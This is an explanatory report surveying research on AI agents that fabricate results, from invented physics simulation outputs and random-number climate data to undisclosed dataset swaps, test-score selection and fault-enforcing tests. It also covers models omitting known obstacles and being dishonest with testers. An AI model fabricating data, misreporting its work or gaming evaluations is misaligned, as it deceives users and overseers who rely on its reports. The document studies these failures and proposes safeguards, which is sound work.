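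### Inventing a result instead of computing it

The missing data can also be something the agent was supposed to compute. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents published physics papers and, in 30 tasks, asked them to write the simulations from scratch and reproduce the numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, so the researchers had correct results for comparison.

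In several tasks, the agents fabricated their output. An agent would write plausible simulation code, which then crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. The agent then filled the required output files using a simplified formula, hard-coded numbers or a curve fitted by hand, instead of finding the cause of the failure. The files were in the required format, so it was hard to tell from them alone that the simulation had not produced the numbers.

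One task used a method for calculating the behaviour of long chains of interacting quantum particles. The method builds up the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the result. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that drew the figures did not use the simulation, and instead calculated smooth curves from a decay formula whose constants the agent had typed in. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

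The instructions had forbidden hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues think that agents gradually drift from such instructions during a long task, as repeated debugging separates them from the original request.

In March 2026, the best agent in the study, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions, which essentially meant delivering all the required files, but 21% for the accuracy of the data in them. The other five agents scored 67% to 90% for instructions and 9% to 16% for accuracy. None of the six scored above 90% on all the measures in any task. A check that looked only for complete files would have passed most of this work.

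The 21% does not measure honesty, because many of the wrong numbers came from genuine attempts. In one task, the agent left out a factor of i, the square root of minus one, which made an entire table of results invalid. In another, a missing step in a calculation moved a laser pulse outside the period that the agent was meant to plot, so the output was almost zero throughout. Programs with such mistakes can finish running without producing an error message. Qiu and colleagues do not report how much of the inaccurate data was fabricated. The scores are for models that their developers have since replaced.

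The behaviour also appeared in tools that scientists had built for their own field. Kuznetsov and colleagues, mostly at the Alfred Wegener Institute, a German centre for polar and marine research, published a catalogue of 28 incidents from four systems they developed between 2023 and 2026. In two of the systems, one of them multi-agent, a download of climate data failed and agents filled the variables with random numbers, giving them names that suggested climate model output. Later code could average, plot and fit trends to the numbers as though they came from a real simulation.

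In one such run, the agent needed data from an archive that charges for downloads. It tried every route to the data, reached a payment page that it could not get past without a person, and then invented the data. A person noticed only on reading the final response. Early in development, the group also found that its software had published made-up climate averages and lookup tables with high confidence, citing real but unrelated datasets. The citations made the invention harder to detect because a reader who looked up a dataset would have found that it existed.

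Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring any rates from the catalogue, because it consists of incidents that someone happened to record. The catalogue does show that the behaviour occurs without researchers breaking tools on purpose. This is also an obvious concern for automated research systems whose job includes generating their own datasets.

### Making a failure hard to ignore

The Earth scientists dealt with the random numbers by adding a checker that reads an agent's code before it runs. The checker blocks any code that uses a random-number generator to fill a variable meant to hold model output, and it has already done so in practice. This safeguard doesn't depend on the agent remembering a rule or choosing to be honest.

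They solved the problem of the made-up climate averages differently, by banning synthetic substitutes. A tool that cannot reach its real source must return an explicit failure that names what is missing and has a low confidence rating. The next agent then receives a statement that the data is unavailable, instead of an empty table or a believable number, and would have to ignore that statement to carry on as usual.

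The hard stop is limited because it looks for a particular pattern. The physics agent that drew smooth curves from a formula didn't need random numbers, and an agent can also type invented text straight into a file. Kuznetsov and colleagues' wider design includes a check for typed-in results, which would catch some of these cases. The checker can't forbid all random numbers, because many legitimate simulations depend on them.

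An explicit failure message is more general, but it works only if the answer format allows one. The group therefore made a design rule that "unknown" must be an acceptable answer. This is also an easy way to reduce the pressure from fixed answer formats, since a developer can add "could not read the file" to the permitted replies. Kuznetsov and colleagues also propose that data services return a list of what the agent requested, what they delivered and what they left out. An agent could then discover that a delivery was incomplete before using it.

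Telling agents not to make things up also helps, but doesn't eliminate the problem. Guo and colleagues added user instructions not to guess or simulate, and to report any problem promptly. On tasks that depended on a local file, the share of answers that hid the problem fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM.

The problem has persisted in more recent models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI cancelled the release, planned for October 2026, partly because the model had not been honest with testers about which actions it had performed.

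OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. They scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that its developers did not intend. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The word "known" means that the models had noticed the obstacles. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

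This finding is about not reporting a failure, which is less serious than inventing a file to hide it. An agent might, for example, not mention a missing file after finding a good copy elsewhere. The tests may also not reflect ordinary use well, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Still, the result is a regression from GPT-5, which had done well at telling the user when a requested file did not exist.

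OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. A company that runs the same models in its own software may have to write such instructions itself and give them to every subagent as well as the orchestrator.

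## Research teams that make their own datasets and choose their own results

Most of the agents described so far invented data because they could not get real data. Automated research systems have also made their own datasets when the real ones were on the same computer. These systems then choose which results to publish, which can make a method look better than it is even if every number is genuine.

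### From an idea to a finished paper

An automated research system, or "AI scientist", turns a short description of a problem into a research paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) describe the usual workflow as proposing a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. They tested two prominent open-source systems that do machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

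Both systems try many experiments and use an internal score, which the researchers call a reward function, to choose which ones to continue. Agent Laboratory scores each finished experiment between 0 and 1 and continues from the one with the highest score. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments, compares the candidates as a group and selects the most promising one for more work or for the paper.

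Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts to keep such choices fair. A program learns from the training set, the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they use the test set once, at the end. If they instead pick the version with the best test score, they are partly selecting for luck, as the orchestrator did when it kept the best of twenty parsers. In both systems, the reward function had access to the test scores.

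### A puzzle that no model could have memorised

Language models are trained on so much of the internet that they may score well on a public dataset partly from memory. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol is one of four shapes in one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" and "an even number of squares", and a row is accepted only if it meets all of them. The AI scientist has to design a program that learns the rule from labelled rows. Since the researchers made up the rules and generated the rows, no model could have seen the answers in training.

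Controlling the data also let them set a limit on honest scores. Suppose they flip 20% of the labels in the test set at random. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so it will score 80%. It can't do better except by luck, because nothing in a row indicates whether its label is wrong. In general:

highest accuracy to expect = 1 − noise level

A score well above this limit means that the program had access to the test labels or that the score came from different data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set too. They gave the systems the limit as the best known score but didn't tell them about the flipped labels. Each system did 20 runs.

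### Swapping the dataset without saying so

Neither system trained its programs on the test data. The suspicious scores had a different cause.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70%, with code that used only part of the dataset. The one-point excess is small, since chance alone typically moves a score on a 500-row subset by about two points. In another run, it made a synthetic dataset, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below its limit of 70%, so comparing the score with the limit would not have revealed the synthetic data. Agent Laboratory did not disclose either change in the final papers.

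The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit in five of its 20 runs. One score was 80.3% against a limit of 80%, which could easily be luck. The other four were 97.5% and three perfect scores, far too high for a program that has only learned the rule. Luo and colleagues found that in these five runs the system had often taken a smaller sample of the data or made a new dataset, and that its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

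A reader of such a paper would think the method had solved the researchers' puzzle, when it had solved an easier one. The researchers suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick ways to get a high score, but they did not test this. Forty runs are also too few to estimate how often such swaps happen, and the limit catches only substitutes that are easier than the original.

### Choosing datasets and measures

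In another experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 versions of the puzzle. The versions ranged from easy to extremely hard, but Luo and colleagues gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The systems saw only each version's name and best known score, which was lower for the harder ones.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. When the researchers removed the best known scores, the figure was still 79.6%.

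Seeing the best known scores did influence The AI Scientist v2, which chose easy datasets 47.1% of the time with the scores visible and 18.0% without them. An even spread across the five difficulty levels would have given 20%. A high best known score suggests that a dataset is easy, but choosing such a dataset is not quite the same as expecting to beat that score, because a high score leaves less room for improvement and the system chose before running any experiments. Still, results on mostly easy datasets would make the method look better than it is, which is an input gap.

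About two thirds of The AI Scientist v2's research plans did not name a dataset, although the instructions asked for one. In those cases, the system sometimes made one up. A simple safeguard could be a program that rejects any plan that does not name one of the supplied datasets.

The researchers also looked for selective reporting of measures. They defined two kinds of accuracy, one of which gives more weight to rows with more different shapes:

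shape-weighted accuracy = Σ (Cᵢ × correctᵢ) / Σ Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and correctᵢ is 1 if the program classifies that row correctly and 0 otherwise. The other measure uses the number of different colours instead. The two measures are equally reasonable, but the researchers could lower either one by mislabelling rows with many shapes or many colours. A system could then make its results look better by reporting only the higher score.

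The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the instructions listed it second, the system reported both measures in 17 runs and only the shape-weighted one in three. It was the more flattering measure in those three runs, but three runs are too few to suggest that the system chose it for that reason. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs, using alternatives such as training loss instead. The incentive to report selectively was fairly weak, since a simple program the researchers tried scored only about three to five points higher on one measure than on the other. A larger difference might have led to more selective reporting.

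### Choosing results by their test scores

To find out what the reward functions favoured, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system's logs. Each project had five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. Each reward function chose from the original and altered versions of every project ten times each, making 200 choices in each condition.

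| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time, whereas a reward function that ignored test scores would have led to about the same choices both times. Agent Laboratory still chose the best candidate more often than any other, so the test score was only one influence on its decision.

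These results are compatible with the finding that neither system trained on test data, because the reward function used the test scores to choose between programs that were already finished. The experiment doesn't measure how much this selection inflates the results of an ordinary paper. When a candidate does well on all three sets, as in the original condition, choosing it by test score makes little difference. The bias matters most when a system has many candidates of similar quality whose test scores differ mainly by luck.

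*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a newer model, GLM-5.2, that selected by test score more directly. The agent built a detector for network attacks and had to set a threshold for raising an alarm. It wrote a script that submitted candidate thresholds to the service that graded the hidden test and kept the ones that scored best. The log records 128 calls to this service. The detector itself was genuine, but after so many tries the agent had effectively used the hidden test as another validation set.

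*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval. The agents trained many nearly identical versions of a program and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed selection that the rules didn't allow.

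### What an auditor can find

A paper may show no trace of discarded experiments or replaced datasets. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues had a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit research projects for four problems: unsuitable datasets, training on test data, misused measures and choosing results by test score. For each problem, they prepared 200 projects, half of which had the problem.

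The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about as often as a coin flip, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The added material raised the share of flawed projects it caught from 47% to 78% and lowered the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged from 44% to 30%.

Thirty per cent is a high rate of false accusations. If one project in ten had a given flaw, an audit of 1,000 projects would produce about 78 correct accusations and 270 false ones. The auditor would be useful for choosing which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers automatically. The systems had rarely or never trained on test data or misused measures, so the researchers added these flaws to existing projects by hand. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

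The researchers want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Shah presented their findings at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in 2026. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported replies from developers of both systems. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said such systems already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-author of The AI Scientist, agreed and said its developers were not advocating publishing its output as is. But the audit suggests that an overseer who reads only the finished paper would miss much of what went wrong.

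Some accounts of the study include claims that the paper does not support. According to NDTV, Shah said that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The paper shows undisclosed dataset changes but does not link them to disappointing experiments. The online summary of *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk by one of the researchers (Kasirzadeh, 2025), lists peeking at test data during training among the problems, although the study found no such cases.

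### Findings that follow from the agent's own assumptions

Fei and colleagues looked for a much wider range of problems in 800 runs by eight combinations of models and agent software. In each run, a single agent took on one of 100 tasks based on published science and did everything from forming a hypothesis to reviewing its own report.

In one task, an agent running MiniMax M3 did a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It needed average weight gains from feeding trials, but a web tool replied that the figures were in images it could not read and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers." The agent then wrote a script that filled in missing averages using scraps of text and an assumed weight gain for the control group. It pooled these with genuine figures and reported a statistically significant harmful effect at a dose of 15%, with a p-value of 0.047. The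 usual cut-off is 0.05, so a slightly different assumption might have changed the conclusion. The pooling formula treats every input as a measurement, so its margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the guessed values.

The researchers add that some of the inputs were real, that the agent called the step a "reconstruction", and that invented results were rare in their data. Such cases were rare only relative to other categories, ranking 34th out of 45, and the researchers still counted them in 125 of the 800 runs (15.6%). The rate ranged from 3 runs in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. The category includes invented scores, tables and charts, so not all of these runs had invented inputs.

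Circular validation was far more common, at 69% of runs. It means testing an idea on data that the agent generated from the same idea, or relying on another shortcut that makes success likely. A simulation by Claude Sonnet 5 has the same weakness. It compared farmers who sold to private buyers with farmers who sold through cooperatives. The agent set the reliability of payment at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, gave cooperatives more stable contracts too, and then found a gap between the two systems. It ran 400 simulated farmers through 12 seasons with 60 random seeds, but more repetitions could only confirm what it had assumed. The agent admitted this in its own review, but the simulation still could not answer a question about real farmers.

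In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its work but did not correct it. One agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's energy use 22.4% better than a neural network, but the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent called this main finding "uninterpretable" in its review, yet left the comparison in the abstract. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken little work.

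These percentages are probably on the high side. The judge was an AI agent told to describe 25 to 40 separate problems in most runs. If its analysis failed an automatic quality check, it had to try again and list at least five more. It agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but Fei and colleagues do not give separate figures for each category. The percentages also depend on the mix of tasks, since 70 of the 100 were open-ended and had no score to aim for.

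### Newer systems

No published study appears to have repeated the flipped-label or reversed-score experiments on the latest systems. The closest is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of research integrity. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents attempted each one. The agents received the relevant code and data, along with rules of conduct. One rule was that every number in the papers they wrote must match an entry in the logs.

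Of the agents' 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work that the agent had not done and numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions.

The researchers restarted each agent up to five times and asked it to assess its work, stopping early if the agent judged the paper complete. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), reviewers found 58 of 64 self-assessments too lenient.

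A paper failed the integrity check if it broke even one rule. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also came first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model. That model ranked the developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking is more reliable than the failure rate.

They also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. An agent might, for example, report the accuracy of one version of a program as that of another. Searching the agent's files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors. In their data, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of them. Typed-in results and training on test data almost never appeared in the original judgments, which fits the earlier finding that the two AI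 scientist systems did not peek at test data.

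## Tests and mocks written by the agents that wrote the code

Coding agents mostly support their claims with passing tests, rather than with numbers as research agents do. If the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, a pass may show only that the code does what the agent expected. The value of such tests depends largely on where their expected answers came from.

### The test oracle problem

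The oracle is the part of a test that determines whether the program's output is correct. A tool can generate thousands of test inputs, but the correct outputs have to come from somewhere other than the code under test, such as a specification, a person, or an older program known to work. The difficulty of finding such a source is called the test oracle problem.

Older test generators such as EvoSuite run the program and record whatever it returns as the expected answer. Their tests can catch regressions, but the only bugs they can reveal in the original program are those that crash it.

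A language model could do better, because it can read a description of the task or guess a function's purpose from its name. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. The models' expected answers mostly matched what the code did, whether or not the code was correct. The models did up to 15% better when the tests had meaningful names, probably because the names partly reflect what the programmer intended.

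### Three tests that the faulty parser passes

The invoice team's parser, which reads 1.250,00 as 1.25, would pass all of these tests:

- An agent runs the parser on a real invoice for 1.250,00, sees 1.25, and writes a test that expects 1.25. The input is realistic, but the expected answer is the parser's own mistake.
- An agent tests the code that enters totals in the accounts. It replaces the parser with a mock that always returns 1250, then checks that the accounts show 1250. This does test whether the number reaches the accounts, but the parser never runs.
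- An agent tests the parser on twenty sample invoices, all in the style 1,250.00, and works out the expected totals correctly. The samples leave out the only format that causes trouble.

| Test | With the faulty parser | With a corrected parser | Gap it widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value copied from the output | Passes | Fails | Check gap |
| Mock returns the value that the test expects | Passes | Passes | Check gap |
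| Samples leave out the hard format | Passes | Passes | Input gap |

The mocked parser is an example of the check gap because the test would pass whatever the invoice contained. If the test mocked the supplier's server instead, the parser would run on the mock's invoices, and unrealistic ones would widen the input gap.

Copying a test's expected answer from the faulty parser's output does the most lasting damage. When someone fixes the bug, the test fails, and an agent told to keep all tests passing may undo the fix.

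### What happens when the code comes first

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a faulty program misleads the model that tests it. They had five models write Python programs for tasks from three public collections and kept programs that gave some wrong answers. They left out any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, since its faults would have been too easy to find. Each model then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program but passed on a correct one.

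Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests requested later in the same conversation as the faulty program. A separate comparison suggests that the models relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Models that saw both the description and the program did only about two percentage points better than those that saw the program alone.

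Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or question their own tests did not solve the problem. When asked to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. Line coverage would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all the sets of tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines. The models wrote better tests even from deliberately vague descriptions than from the code.

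Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to find, so the 25% is not a detection rate for ordinary programs. It does show that hiding the code only partly solves the problem.

The problem also affects repairs. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examines agents that write both a fix for a reported fault and a test that should fail before the fix and pass after it. When the test was wrong, the fix tended to be wrong too, however convincing that pattern looked. Repair agents were also less successful with a bad test than with no test.

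### Tests that protect a fault

A test that passes on faulty code may stay in a project for months. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large open-source projects. They took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) and planted small faults in the changed code, a technique called mutation testing. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, seeing only the faulty version.

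| Type of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9–37.0% |

In each project, tests that enforced the fault were at least three times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required that error.

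The procedure partly explains this imbalance. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, which is how existing test generators work. Those tools would have thrown away the few tests that revealed faults, because those tests failed. The faults were artificial, so the percentages don't show how many tests in ordinary projects protect real bugs.

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project. At the end of the period studied, 83% to 91% of them still passed only on the faulty code. In nearly all the other cases, someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The developers' own tests would eventually have caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

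### How often agents add mocks

Mocks are often easier to set up than the real component. Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting test-driven development, has complained that language models sometimes choose a mock even when the real object would be fine.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for this habit in public code. They analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named one of these agents or another well-known one, such as Devin.

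This method identified 48,563 agent commits. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and found no errors. That check could not reveal agent commits that had left no trace in those fields, and the study would have counted those commits as human. Such mistakes would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks were identified by searching the names in newly added test code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake".

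Part of that difference may come from which projects use agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that pooling projects can hide or reverse a difference within them. Hora and Robbes therefore compared agents with other contributors to the same repository. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the typical shares were 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors, which they classify as a small effect. In 282 repositories with fewer agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

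Despite its title, the study does not show that agents use too many mocks. The researchers left to future work whether each mock was necessary, whether it behaved like the real component, and whether the mocks let more bugs escape. They also counted commits rather than individual tests, and a large commit has more chances to include a mock.

Projects disagree about what agents should mock. One tells its agents to mock only the language model, while another tells them to mock outside services. Most give no guidance on mocking. In October 2025, about 102,000 of the 112,000 Claude instruction files on GitHub mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

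### Whether writing more tests fixes more faults

Whether an agent writes tests appears to be a weak sign of whether it solved the task. In the study of six models discussed earlier, Chen, Peng and colleagues compared how often agents wrote tests when they succeeded and when they failed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 85% of the faults it fixed and 80% of those it did not. For Kimi K2 Thinking, both figures were about 98%. The largest difference was for DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, at 92.3% and 82.5%.

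Agents also ran their new tests more often on faults they didn't solve, about 6.5 times per fault compared with 4.8 on faults they solved. Agents are likely to spend longer on hard faults, so this difference doesn't show that testing hurts.

The experiment with changed instructions is better evidence, because it compares each model with itself on the same faults. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 fixed 27 faults it had missed before and missed 27 it had fixed, so its total stayed at 359. Gemini 3 Pro fixed five fewer faults when given the same request, and DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner fixed nine fewer when told not to write new tests. Of the 1,363 cases where an agent started or stopped writing test files as instructed, 84% had the same outcome as before.

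Each model tried to fix each fault only once under each set of instructions, so ordinary variation between runs could explain many of the changes. Either way, a new test file is weak evidence that an agent fixed the fault.

### What agents' own checks catch

Agents also check their work without writing test files, for example by compiling a program, opening the file they produced or sending a request to a server they set up. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied these checks in ten agents, each built on a different model. Every agent attempted each of 89 command-line tasks three times.

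For each run, the researchers needed to know what the agent's check had indicated and whether the work was correct at that moment. Three language models read the trace and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then reran the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and graded the result with the task's official tests.

If the solution was wrong, the agent's check could detect the error or miss it. If the solution was right, the check could pass it or raise a false alarm. A repair was a detected error that the agent had corrected by the end of the run. The averages for the ten agents imply roughly the following for every 100 first solutions:

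| First solution | The agent's check found an error | The agent's check found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (68) | 42 detected errors | 26 missed errors |
| Correct (32) | 3 false alarms | 29 correct passes |

The agents checked their work almost every time. As with the invoice tests, a failure was much stronger evidence than a pass. Before the check, a solution had a 32% chance of being correct. A pass raised that to about 52%, while a reported error lowered it to about 7%, because about 93% of reported errors were real.

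The value of a pass also depends on how often the agent's first solutions are correct. GPT-5.5's checks caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% of its own, perhaps because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. Even so, solutions that passed were correct 64% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Qwen, because about half of GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct, compared with 12% of Qwen's.

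On average, the agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. The share of correct solutions rose from 32% at the first complete attempt to 57% at the end. Checking contributed to this gain, but the study has no comparison group of agents that kept working without checking. Some of the first solutions may have been drafts that the agents never intended to submit.

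The labels contain some errors too. On 20 traces that people had reviewed, the three judging models got every label right in 77% to 87% of cases. All the agents used the same software around the model, so rates may differ for other products.

In one of the runs, such a check helped the agent complete a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. The agent's first proof looked finished, but the proof-checking program rejected one line, and the agent corrected it. The oracle was this program, which the agent had not written and whose verdict did not depend on what the agent expected.

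Training may improve both checking and repair. Luo, Wei and colleagues had small models produce a solution and a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They then trained the small models on the stronger model's checks and repairs, and the share of tasks the small models solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

### When self-written tests help

The case for self-written tests is strongest in debugging, where running the program gives the agent information it didn't have. But the agent may trust a wrong expected answer and break working code.

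Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, tried both kinds of feedback on older models. GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each of a set of short programming problems. Nearly 98% of its inputs were valid and 90% of its expected outputs were correct, but all the expected outputs were correct for only 59% of the problems. On the same problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 94.5% to 87.2% after two rounds of repair based on its own tests. With correct tests, it rose to 97.6%. When the researchers showed the model the program's intermediate values without expected answers, the rate barely changed, at 93.9%.

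Most of the programs in that experiment were right from the start, so a failed test was more likely to come from an error in the test. Most of the terminal agents' initial solutions were wrong, which helps explain why the errors they reported were usually real. On harder problems, GPT-4o also gained about three percentage points from its own tests when it was told only whether its program had passed.

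Regression testing avoids much of the oracle problem if someone has already confirmed that the current behaviour is right, because the test should then copy the program's output. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that tests written by a language model caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five. This suggests that an agent can write a useful test right after a fix, to catch the same bug if it comes back. It doesn't show that models write better tests in general, because the model had seen a description of each bug and its fix, and the people who wrote the existing tests had not.

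Existing tests can also be more useful than new ones. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that shows an agent which of a project's tests relate to the code it is changing. In one setup, the tool raised the share of reported faults the agent resolved from 24% to 32%. In another, an agent told to write tests first, but not shown which existing tests were relevant, broke more working features than it did with no special instructions.

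Writing a test before the code can still make a vague request explicit. In the test-first procedure from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the agent takes the expected answer from the reported problem, never from the code's current output, and confirms that the test fails for the right reason before changing the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for existing tests. It keeps a test's input, hides the faulty program from the model, and has the model fill in the expected answer from the written description.

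Such methods have had encouraging but uneven results. *REAgent*, which first turns a fault report into detailed requirements, produced correct tests 23% to 46% of the time, compared with 13% when a model wrote them directly. In a comparison on 20 web applications, *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found that the same agent did better with every test-first method tried than without one. But in some other runs, wrong verdicts led the agent to repair features that already worked, and it ran out of attempts before reaching the real defects.

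If an agent working on the invoice reader had to write down the expected total for 1.250,00 before running the parser, it would have to decide whether the invoice was for €1.25 or €1,250. It could ask someone in accounts. But it would need to know that such invoices existed, and it could not have learned this from its own twenty samples.

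## When another agent does the checking

An agent that has never seen a continental European invoice is unlikely to write a test for one, but a second agent might. Many teams therefore use a separate agent as a verifier. How much the verifier helps depends on whether it actually examines the work and whether it makes different mistakes from the first agent.

### Errors that the worker and the verifier share

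Suppose a worker gets 20% of its results wrong and a verifier accepts a quarter of those. Then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of all results are wrong but get through. If three such verifiers must all approve a result and their mistakes are unrelated, the figure drops to 0.20 × 0.25³, or about 0.3%.

Now suppose half of the worker's errors come from a mistake the verifier also makes, such as always reading a comma in a number as a thousands separator. The verifier accepts all of these results because it would have produced them itself. It still catches three quarters of the other errors, so 10% + (10% × 0.25) = 12.5% of all results are wrong but get through.

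| Verifiers that must approve | Wrong results that get through, unrelated errors | Wrong results that get through, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 5% | 12.5% |
| Two | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| Three | 0.3% | 10.2% |

In general, let w be the worker's error rate, r the fraction of its errors that all the verifiers share, and a the probability that a verifier accepts any other error. With k verifiers, the share of results that are wrong but get through is

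w × (r + (1 − r) × aᵏ)

Adding verifiers shrinks only the second term. With half the errors shared, no number of verifiers can bring the figure below 10%.

A developer can easily miss this problem when testing a verifier. The verifier won't share most of the mistakes that the developer plants in correct work, so it will seem to accept 25% of wrong results. But it accepts 62.5% of the worker's real errors, or 12.5 out of every 20.

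Two agents can share a misunderstanding because they run on the same model or received the same ambiguous instructions. They can also rely on the same invented data, such as the team's twenty sample invoices.

### Separate programs with the same faults

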